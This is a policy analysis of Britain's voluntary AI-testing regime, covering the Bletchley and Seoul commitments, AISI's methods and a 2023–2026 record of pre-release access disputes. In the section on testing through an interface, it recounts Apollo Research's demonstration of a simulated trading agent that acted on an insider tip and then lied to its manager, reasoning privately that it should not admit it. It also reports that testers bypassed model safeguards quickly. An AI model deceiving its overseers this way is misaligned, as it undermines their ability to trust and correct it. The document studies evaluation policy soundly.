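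Elsewhere in the white paper, the UK government was much more optimistic about Parliament, writing that Britain's "strong sovereign parliamentary system" could reliably introduce targeted measures as problems emerged, including by amending existing law. The two views are hard to reconcile. A law that goes out of date is a smaller problem if Parliament can amend it quickly. But if Parliament is slow, waiting for clear evidence of danger means that people will be exposed to it for years before any law takes effect.

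A statute can also leave its technical details for others to update. In February 2024 the UK government proposed "dynamic thresholds" to decide which models a future law would cover, so that the law could keep pace with the technology. This proposal at least partly answered ministers' own objection to legislating. The flexibility of non-statutory principles was also of little use for frontier models, because no existing regulator was responsible for applying the principles to the developers.

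### Foreign developers

Camrose told the Lords hearing that no Chinese companies had signed up to Britain's testing agreements. Those that had were "for the most part, American", apart from Mistral AI in France. DeepMind was based in Britain, but Google owned it. He told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that the voluntary approach "brings the industry with us" because it was not "some top-down new set of rules". He did not say that companies would withdraw if the government compelled them, though he feared that legislation on copyright would send developers to countries over which Britain had no control.

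In *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence* (2023), Matthew Gill and Paul Shepley of the Institute for Government distinguished between developing AI and applying it. They wanted Britain to regulate the application of AI as effectively as possible, but thought it could achieve little in the long term by regulating development more strictly than international standards, because developers might move abroad or fall behind their competitors. They thought a delay at home would be worthwhile only if the government used the time to build an international consensus or prepare the public. They made a possible exception for existential threats from artificial general intelligence, which might in some scenarios justify much more costly precautions.

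That exception matters because Sunak had mentioned losing human control over AI in his speech, though only as an unlikely extreme. Gill and Shepley also saw a risk that the light-touch approach could leave Britain with little influence over detailed rules if the United States and the European Union worked on them together.

Britain could probably do little about a model that an American company trained in America, but it could set conditions for selling that model to British customers. Ministers were about to do this for internet-connected consumer products, such as smart speakers. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, due to take effect in 2024, manufacturers would have to meet minimum security requirements before offering these products in Britain. A similar condition on AI models would apply wherever the developer was based. A developer might respond by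 keeping its model out of Britain, and businesses and the public would then lose the use of it. But Sunak had boasted that all the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters, so they had some reason to stay. The UK government evidently did not think that the developers' location ruled out a law, because in February 2024 it said it would continue to assess whether binding requirements needed "extraterritorial reach", meaning that they would apply to companies abroad.

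In 2023 ministers had very little experience to show whether companies cooperate more when nobody compels them. Companies had promised them access, but ministers had yet to see how those promises would work over several rounds of competing releases.

### When ministers expected to legislate

On 14 November 2023 Camrose told the Lords that the government was "by no means anti legislation" and might act if it found substantial risks that non-statutory measures could not deal with. According to Hansard, when the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked if he was embarrassed that ministers seemed to care more about regulating pedicabs in London than AI, he said he was "not embarrassed in the slightest". TNW's *UK won’t regulate AI anytime soon, minister says* (2023) reported that two days later he told a *Financial Times* conference there would be no British law on AI "in the short term".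 He argued that premature rules could do more harm than good. UKTN's *UK will not regulate AI in the ‘short term’* (2023) quotes him as adding that they do not make anybody "as safe as it sounds". On 28 November he told the Lords committee that there was "no set timeline", but that he suspected binding requirements would inevitably come.

In section 5.2 of its February 2024 response, the UK government explained why it might legislate on frontier AI. Ministers still wanted to regulate most AI according to its use. But because one flawed general-purpose model could do harm in many sectors at once, they thought it might work better to place new responsibilities on its developer. They also expected voluntary measures to become harder to manage if more companies learned to build highly capable systems. This position was a noticeable change from the white paper, in which ministers had worried that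 giving developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation.

The law ministers described would cover only developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems. The government would identify these systems by combining the computing power used in training with tests of what a model could do in risky areas. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks, meet standards of corporate governance and deal with harms such as misuse or unfair bias. Ministers also noted an emerging consensus on the need to explore testing the most powerful systems before release, including those that developers planned to release openly. They left open how regulators would enforce the rules, what powers regulators would need and when it might be necessary to pause a model's development.

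In paragraph 76, ministers listed what would have to be true before they legislated:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and the government had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
- The government was not confident enough that all relevant parties would implement voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not effectively reduce the risks.
- The government was confident that binding measures would reduce the risks significantly "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

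These are sensible questions to ask before passing a law, but they are much less useful for predicting when one would come. Ministers did not say how any of them would be measured or who would decide. They had already largely accepted the point about legal powers, writing in the same chapter that many existing frameworks "may not effectively mitigate" the risks of these systems. The proposed thresholds would have determined which developers a law covered, but would not have obliged the government to introduce one. Even if a company had refused AISI access, or AISI had found a dangerous capability, ministers could still have concluded that the conditions were not all met.

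The chapter gave no date for a bill either. Ministers' clearest statement about timing was that they would "legislate when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". They promised to consult experts over the summer of 2024 and publish an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year, but Sunak's government left office in July.

Bloomberg Law's *UK Starts Drafting AI Regulations for Most Powerful Models* (2024) cited unnamed sources who said on 15 April that the department was in the early stages of devising legislation. It added that no bill was imminent and that ministers would probably wait for an AI conference in France before launching a consultation. City AM's *UK government set to speed up regulation of AI models like ChatGPT and Google Gemini*, which drew on the *Financial Times*, described a law that would require developers of the most advanced models to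 share their algorithms with the government and prove that they had carried out safety tests. Computing's *UK government taking fresh look at AI regulation* described the department as only "developing its thinking".

These reports relied on anonymous sources, and it is hard to tell how far the work had gone. Sunak's spokesman, Dave Pares, did not confirm a bill and, according to PYMNTS, repeated that the government was in no "rush" but that all countries would eventually need to legislate. Camrose took much the same line a couple of weeks before the summit in South Korea. When Lord Empey regretted a "loss of momentum" since Sunak's early initiative, Camrose replied that the government had always thought it better to understand AI more deeply before legislating (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Viscount Camrose and Lord Empey*). The leaks fit a strategy of testing and learning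 before drafting, but they could equally reflect political pressure, since none of the accounts linked the drafting to anything AISI had found in a model.

### Three tests of "test first, legislate later"

The government could reasonably ask for time to learn before legislating. Waiting was a coherent strategy only if the government knew what it was waiting for, could keep learning until that happened and would use what it learned. Its record can be judged against these three conditions.

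The government's strategy requires AISI's testing to inform the law. Camrose told the Lords that better scientific understanding would allow "evidence-based legislation" where necessary, and ministers wrote that AISI's work would be "fundamental" to the regulatory framework. To meet this standard, the government would need to show that AISI's findings had affected a decision about regulation, however good the research was. For instance, if AISI found that a certain kind of safeguard failed repeatedly, ministers might propose to make developers fix it. They could also use the findings to justify not legislating, provided that they published enough for others to check the reasoning.

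**The government must state the point at which it would legislate.** It could choose a date, a level of dangerous capability or an event, such as a developer's refusal to submit a model. Ministers could not have known in 2023 exactly what a law should contain, but they could have committed to introducing one once a stated point was reached. Developers would then have known what to expect, and Parliament could have held ministers to the commitment. The conditions in paragraph 76 are too vague, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the government had met any of them.

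Waiting for evidence of danger before legislating depends on AISI having access to models in the meantime. AISI would need to see the most capable models before their release, and any whose developers expected an unwelcome result, with enough time and information to test them properly. If companies withheld these models, AISI would have less evidence of danger, and ministers would have less reason to legislate. Camrose's promise to treat a refusal as evidence in its own right was meant to prevent this, but it would work only if ministers found out about the refusal and then introduced a bill.

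## What AI companies agreed to at Bletchley and how voluntary testing worked

Between June 2023 and May 2024 the British government announced three sets of promises from AI companies about safety and testing. It published the texts of the second and third, and no company promised in either one to give AISI a model before release. Sunak nevertheless described the second, which came out of the Bletchley summit, as an agreement to test new models before they were released.

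### "Early or priority access"

In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, to help the government build better tests and understand what the models could do. The published speech has one sentence on the pledge and does not specify which models the companies would share, in what form or for how long. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged.

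The pledge of early or priority access gave the companies a lot of leeway. Early access suggests that officials would see a model before the public did, while priority access could mean only that they would go to the front of the queue for a model already on sale. Either would have kept the pledge, but officials could warn of a danger before launch only if they had early access.

### What Sunak announced on 2 November

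Sunak was much more definite at the end of the Bletchley summit. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that "like-minded governments and AI companies" had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. In a UK government press release issued the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called the agreement "historic". Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) accepted his account, reporting that developers had agreed to have new models independently tested before they reached the market.

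The published text is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a "chair's statement of session outcomes". Britain chaired the session, so this was its summary of what the participants had agreed, and it carries no signatures. It names ten countries and the European Union:

- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.
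- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the day before but is not on this list.

According to the statement, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They announced a "shared objective" of supporting public trust and a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. They acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment for harmful capabilities before and after deployment. Developers were responsible for designing and running safety tests, and governments had an "increasing role" in ensuring outside evaluations took place.

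Sunak was therefore right that the companies had accepted testing before release as a principle, and it was new for so many of them to do so alongside governments. But no company promised in the statement to give AISI a model, and the word "access" does not appear in it, although Sunak's speech referred to "privileged access". The statement also doesn't specify which models governments would test, how long before launch they would receive them, or what would happen if a developer declined.

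The companies may have promised more in private. Camrose spoke later that month of testing agreements that companies had signed up to, but neither Sunak's speech nor the press release gave any terms. Three executives made supportive but vague statements in the UK government's announcement of AISI's launch, and none of them mentioned giving AISI a model before release. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to "working with the Institute", Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely", and Nick Clegg of Meta hoped to help develop "workable benchmarks".

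The statement also raised the question of which government would do the testing. It referred to outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries", which would have left most frontier models to the United States. Governments planned to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed, when they could do so safely and "appropriately", and reserved the right to protect their citizens from models deployed in their territory. Even so, on a strict reading, Britain could expect to oversee tests of models that Google DeepMind built in London, and would have to rely on goodwill or the US government for the rest.

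Other participants were more cautious than Sunak. In the UK government press release that announced the agreement, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called voluntary commitments good but said they "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Six months later, the same ten countries and the European Union only "acknowledged" the chair's statement in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

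Later accounts of the promise also differed. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published that February, says companies had agreed to "work with governments to collaborate on testing", which is close to the chair's statement. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) refers instead to a commitment made before the summit, under which Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic would give AISI their latest models before release. Microsoft was not among the companies Sunak had named in June. The government had not published a list of companies and terms, so people had to piece the promise together from accounts like these.

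### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The third set of promises, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was much more specific. It came out on 21 May, during a summit that Britain co-hosted with South Korea. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists 16 companies, and the government had added others by February 2025. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* counts nine American firms among the original 16, along with companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

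Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, it would not develop or deploy that model. Companies made these promises in their own names, and anyone could check whether a framework had appeared on time. However, each company would set its own thresholds and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them.

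The commitments gave AISI very little. Companies would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their "home governments" and by other bodies those governments chose. A company's home government was that of the country where it had its headquarters, and none of the original 16 companies was British. Google DeepMind is based in London but was covered only through its American parent. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

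In a press release, the UK government again went a little beyond the text, saying that developers would take input from "governments and AI Safety Institutes" when setting thresholds. The commitments mention "trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate, but do not name the institutes. Sunak said the commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the scientific report that the Bletchley countries supported, welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

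### How AISI planned to test a model

AISI's founding paper of November 2023 and the approach it published in February 2024 describe the planned testing methods in some detail, but give much less detail about the terms on which developers would cooperate.

AISI did not have the staff to evaluate every release, so it first chose the models it estimated were most likely to have harmful capabilities. It said it based these estimates on measures such as the computing power used in training and how widely the developer expected to make the model available. It would consider both openly released models and those kept behind access controls. Choosing a model in effect meant asking to test it, and AISI could ask to test an unreleased model only if it knew the model existed.

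The developer decided what kind of access to give. Ministers said in the founding paper that they wanted AISI's researchers to carry out "unhindered" evaluations, but they set no minimum level of access. By May 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, access usually meant prompting a model through its application programming interface (API), the connection that other companies' software uses to send the model text and receive its replies. AISI could not examine the model's training data.

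With access agreed, AISI could use four main techniques:

1. **Automated tests** put large sets of questions to the model and compare its answers with those of other models. They are broad but shallow, and help testers decide where to look more closely.
2. **Red-teaming** brings in specialists, for example in biology or cybersecurity, who spend time trying to draw out dangerous abilities and break the model's safeguards.
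3. **Human uplift studies** measure how much the model helps a person with a harmful task, compared with existing tools such as internet search.
4. **Agent evaluations** give the model tools, such as a web browser, and test what it can do with little supervision.

AISI had already tried some of these methods on existing models before the summit. When its researchers put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. AISI and the British company Faculty AI also found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, while more sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours. A third study, with the security firm Trail of Bits, suggested that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks in a cyberattack. That study relied on experts' judgement and had no comparison group of novices working without a model, so it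 is weaker evidence that models give novices an advantage. Officials described this early work as demonstrations for the summit's guests rather than robust research.

Neither document set a minimum time for testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators' time with a model ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough to run existing tests, but probably not enough to design new ones for an unexpected ability, or to find out why a test failed and run it again. Longer testing also takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

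The developer would receive AISI's feedback, but no guarantee that it was accurate. AISI could also share findings with ministers, regulators, other governments, companies and the team in the department that monitored AI risks across the economy. The public would see only "a select portion" of the results, because AISI would withhold commercially sensitive and national security information. AISI also kept its methods secret so that developers could not train their models to pass the tests. This was a sensible precaution for tests involving biological weapons, but it made it hard for Parliament or outside researchers to tell whether AISI had missed something.

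If tests revealed a serious problem, AISI could tell the developer and warn ministers, but it was not a regulator and could not delay or block a release. It described itself as a "secondary check". In AISI's founding paper, the UK government said only that it was "developing processes" for companies to respond to the institute's findings and act on risks that governments identified. A cooperative developer might strengthen its safeguards, retrain the model or postpone the launch. If a developer refused, ministers could criticise it or start work on a bill, but might not do either before the launch.

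The UK government's later *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits AISI's findings with helping companies to strengthen their safeguards. Developers can improve safeguards relatively easily, but a finding is harder to act on when it would require them to give up a product or a launch date. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society, concluded that worrying results rarely led developers to slow down significantly. Several interviewees mentioned OpenAI's delay of GPT-4 to carry out red-teaming and add safeguards as an exception, though OpenAI made that decision itself.

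The institute contrasted this with the US Federal Trade Commission, which had recently made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete the models and related data from a racially biased facial recognition system, and banned it from using facial recognition for five years. AISI had no comparable power to act on its test results.

### What testers can learn through an interface

Different kinds of access to a model help testers answer different questions about it. If a model refuses to answer a question about making a pathogen more dangerous, a tester who can only type prompts cannot easily tell whether it is unable to answer or has been trained not to. The difference matters because a determined user may get past the refusal, and a thief who steals the model may remove it.

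Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, they also see some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which can make measurements more precise. White-box access lets testers examine the whole system, including the internal activity that produces an answer, and fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples.

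Prompting a model through an interface can reveal a good deal, as when Faculty AI quickly broke safeguards. A developer can make this testing more informative, without exposing the model's workings, by providing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and switching off the filters that block dangerous answers. If that version still can't help with the pathogen, testers have better evidence that it lacks the knowledge. They learn still more if they can read the model's reasoning. In a demonstration that Apollo Research built for the summit, a simulated trading agent acted on an illegal insider tip and then often lied to its manager about it. The researchers could read its private notepad, where it had reasoned that it was better not to admit what it had done.

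Testing a helpful-only model still leaves some questions open. If a developer releases a model openly, or criminals steal it, other people can fine-tune it, and *Under the radar?* cites evidence that fine-tuning can easily override a model's safety mechanisms. To find out what the model could do if misused, testers need to modify it too. The essay *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* likewise argues that evaluators need deep access because whoever holds a stolen or released model has full access to it.

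If testers could inspect the training data, they could also check whether the developer had removed hazardous material before training and whether the model had already seen the test questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares the second problem to a pupil seeing the exam paper in advance. AISI's secrecy about its own tests reduces this risk, but it doesn't show what the model learned from the rest of its data. In *Safety first?* the institute argued that without the data it was very hard to assess whether a model might have unforeseen capabilities, or whether the developer could have done more to prevent them.

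The institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer gives AISI one version of a model and later releases another with different safety features. This can happen without dishonesty, since developers routinely adjust models up to launch and afterwards. Small changes can affect a model's behaviour in unpredictable ways, so a good result for the earlier version might be weak evidence about the one that millions of people use. AISI would need to know what had changed, and would ideally test the final version again.

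The institute also argued, much as ministers had in the white paper, that safety depends on how people use a model. Deeper access would not solve this. The criticism applies more to bias or bad medical advice than to help with biological weapons, where the knowledge a model contains is a large part of the danger and testing the model directly therefore makes more sense.

Many of the experts the institute interviewed agreed that evaluations can show that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. Shallow access makes this problem worse. If AISI gets dangerous instructions from a model through an API, the finding stands despite the limited access. If it finds nothing after a few days of prompting, the model may be harmless or the testers may have missed something, so ministers would have to be careful about treating the result as reassurance. AISI was therefore right to say that it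 did not aim to designate any system as "safe", but that disclaimer is harder to reconcile with Sunak's promise of "peace of mind" for the public.

### The case for voluntary terms

An official told the Lords that voluntary agreements let AISI start work without waiting for legislation. By 5 February 2024, three months after its launch, AISI had begun testing models before release, according to its third progress report. Speed mattered because developers planned to release more powerful models in 2024. But a voluntary system can later lose some of the time it saves if officials and companies have to negotiate access again for each model. Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards for evaluations partly because they would reduce these negotiations.

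AISI also needed people who understood frontier models, most of whom worked for the developers or in universities. It hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and took on 23 researchers between October and February. Companies and civil society groups offered to lend it staff. It's plausible that developers were more willing to lend engineers to a research partner than to an inspector who might later penalise them, and that some researchers preferred science to enforcement. The government gave no evidence of this, and AISI's large budget and unusually interesting work could also have attracted staff. Borrowed staff have a conflict of interest if they help judge a product made by their employer or its rival.

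Trade secrets are a stronger reason for caution. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. Testers who assess several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Early access can also lead to leaks of a launch date or an embarrassing result. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can limit what leaves its premises and insist on terms it trusts, which may make it willing to show more than the minimum.

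Safeguards can also protect trade secrets, whether or not testing is voluntary. Developers can require confidentiality agreements, give testers temporary accounts or let them read documents only in a secure room, as companies in other industries do. EleutherAI, a research group, worked with the privacy organisation OpenMined to show that outsiders could query a private training dataset without seeing the data. British public companies must already open their accounts to registered auditors every year, even though the accounts are sensitive. Trade secrets are therefore a better reason to control how testers get access than to let a developer refuse it.

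The government also hoped that a voluntary system would build trust. The founding paper noted that developers had no clear way to tell the government what they knew, and that competition law and intellectual property concerns limited what they could tell one another. AISI could act as a "trusted intermediary". A developer might be more open about an alarming result with a body that could help fix the problem than with a regulator that could fine the company. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews offer some indirect support for this, since one interviewee said that companies were often reluctant to document details of their models because they feared legal liability.

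But the testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they test. According to *Under the radar?*, access to models often depended on an evaluator's relationship with the developer, and one interviewee warned that this could compromise the evaluator's independence. AISI was under less of this pressure because it was publicly funded and did not need the developers' money, but it still relied on them for access to new models.

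## Which models the institute was able to test, 2023 to 2026

AISI publishes only a selection of its results, and no British law required developers to disclose whether they had given it a model. The public record of what it tested therefore consists of press reports, statements from ministers and companies, and the few cases AISI has described. Some of the most important claims come from anonymous sources.

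The main evidence for early 2024 is a Politico article, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised in its newsletter. At the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on two models. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) and an article in *Time* magazine both give Google's account of what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) describes AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cover the disputes of September 2026. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes AISI's letter to Parliament and a minister's speech the following month.

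| Date | Developer and model | Did AISI have access before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 | Reportedly not | Center for AI Safety |
| By April 2024 | Google DeepMind, model not named | Reportedly yes | Center for AI Safety |
| By April 2024 | OpenAI and Meta, models not named | Reportedly not | Center for AI Safety |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Joint British and American report |
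| December 2024 | OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Joint British and American report |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, only afterwards | Nolan; *Time* for the timing |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, for less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear; AISI published results within six days of the announcement | Farrell |
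| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | The Tribune, quoting AISI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | ITPro, quoting the Cabinet Office |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not; neither company confirmed it | Kelly |
| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Yes, before its wider release | The Tribune, quoting the AI minister |

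### The argument over Politico's report

In April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let AISI test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 in March without giving AISI early access. Four people close to the matter told Politico that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not given AISI access to those either.

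The companies did not deny this, and they gave reasons for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said that Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do it. Nick Clegg of Meta, who had supported AISI's launch, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules. According to the Center for AI Safety, other people at AI companies worried about intellectual property leaks and delayed releases.

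The Center concluded that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests, and it called for legal requirements. Readers of the newsletter soon questioned whether the companies had made such a commitment. One suspected that Politico had turned a vague statement into a commitment as the claim passed from person to person, and said there was no good source for any promise. The newsletter's writer then revised the opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully, but still thought the companies had probably made some verbal agreement, partly because none of them had denied it when Politico asked. In the writer's view, they had broken the spirit of an agreement but nothing in writing. The published Bletchley text is consistent with this, since it contains no promise by any company to hand over a model.

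One participant in an online discussion of the article disputed its facts, saying that people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had told them privately that Politico was very wrong and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. According to the participant, these people could not say more because information about unreleased models is secret. The claim deserves little weight because it is anonymous and second-hand and doesn't identify a model. It is also hard to reconcile with Clark's remarks, at least for Claude 3. But the secrecy is real, and it would have made such a claim very hard to prove even if it were true. AISI's statement in February that it had begun pre-release testing doesn't settle the dispute, because it would have been true even if only one company had shared its models.

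Politico's article is fairly strong evidence about Anthropic's release in March 2024, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI was doing in private. Ministers could not point to a public list of tests to answer the article.

### The joint tests of late 2024

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies Politico had criticised, shared models within the year. In November 2024 AISI and the US AI Safety Institute published a joint report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before Anthropic released it in October. In December they published another on OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering.

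Joint testing partly dealt with Clegg's complaint about multiple jurisdictions, since a developer could cooperate with both governments at once. It also tied AISI's access more closely to the American institute's, which helped while the two governments agreed about testing. In September 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the governments committed to "advancing the partnership" between AISI and the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They planned to exchange staff and improve their understanding of what the most advanced models could do.

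### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute concerned Google DeepMind, the one company that Politico had credited with cooperating. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as a "preview" and claimed that the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks. It published no model card at the time. A model card is the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later, and a longer report in late June. Google also declined to confirm whether AISI had tested the model.

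On 29 August PauseAI, a campaign group, published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. They called its conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that had tested each model and say when. The signatories included Lord Browne of Ladyton, who in November 2023 had questioned the government's delay over AI law.

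Google told Nolan that it was meeting its public commitments. A spokesperson said its models went through rigorous checks "including by U.K. AISI" and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told *Time* that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. The two statements are compatible, but anyone who read only the first could easily have assumed that AISI received the model before its release.

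The parliamentarians had a better case about disclosure than about testing. The Seoul commitments did not require Google to give AISI anything before launch. They required it only to say whether it had involved outsiders, and for months Google did not say. The letter's definition of deployment also mattered, because a company that calls its first public version a preview can claim to be testing before full release when millions of people already use the model. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups were worried about this sort of novel release.

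Like Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed little. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's disclosures, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That was a reasonable argument, since some of OpenAI's other models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But the voluntary system also let developers decide which of their models deserved outside attention.

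### How far access had grown by the end of 2025

In September 2025, Hersey described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as still sharing models with the British and American testing bodies, though no rule required it. That was much more access than Politico had found seventeen months earlier. Hersey thought the companies were cultivating these relationships partly to avoid stricter regulation. If so, the government's threat to legislate may have encouraged them to share models, even without a bill.

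AISI used the access to build a testing record that few other public bodies could match. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round the safeguards of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, but they found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

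Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said AISI was working with developers to find and fix weaknesses before the models were in wide use. The figures he was promoting do not show how often that happened, because a trend across several years can include models that AISI tested after launch. The length of access also varied, and the table records even AISI's brief access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "yes".

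Britain had named ten companies at Bletchley, but every confirmed pre-release test in the table involved Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Either the other companies shared less, or nobody reported what they shared.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the American export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. The company judged it too risky for general release and gave it to selected American companies that run important technology, so that they could repair their systems first.

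Within six days AISI had published the results of its cybersecurity tests, according to Farrell. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, without human help, all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Two days later the government warned business leaders of the increased risk in an open letter and advised them on what to do. This was probably the clearest case so far of AISI's testing leading quickly to government action, but ministers placed no new requirement on the developer. Farrell admired the speed but thought that Britain's response lacked enforcement powers and that public authorities should have a say in decisions such as whether to deploy Mythos.

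It is unclear whether AISI received Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. ITPro later wrote that AISI had access when the model launched in April, but called it Mythos 5, which is the name of a later model. The timing matters less than usual because Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. When a developer sells a model openly, AISI can at least test it as a customer after launch, with the model's safeguards in place, but it can test a model restricted to chosen partners only if the developer includes AISI among them.

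In June the American government also restricted access. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a public model with extra safeguards against cyber misuse, and Mythos 5, a more powerful model for a limited group. A few days later, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. It cited national security and a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic described the bypass as narrow, but suspended both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The order presumably covered AISI's British staff.

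The restrictions lasted a few weeks. AISI later published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in Mythos 5, so it worked with that model at some point. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest systems, according to a Russian-language summary, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

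### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, presenting it as its most advanced model in cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the fields that had most worried Sunak's government in 2023. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the American government to extend access to other partners as quickly as possible.

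About a week later the *Financial Times* reported that AISI was not among the recipients. ITPro described it as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, though Anthropic had released Claude 3 in 2024 without AISI testing it first. An unnamed British government source told the *Financial Times* that national security officials feared AISI might stop receiving the most advanced models. Some officials also suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic had acted at the US government's request. Anthropic declined to comment.

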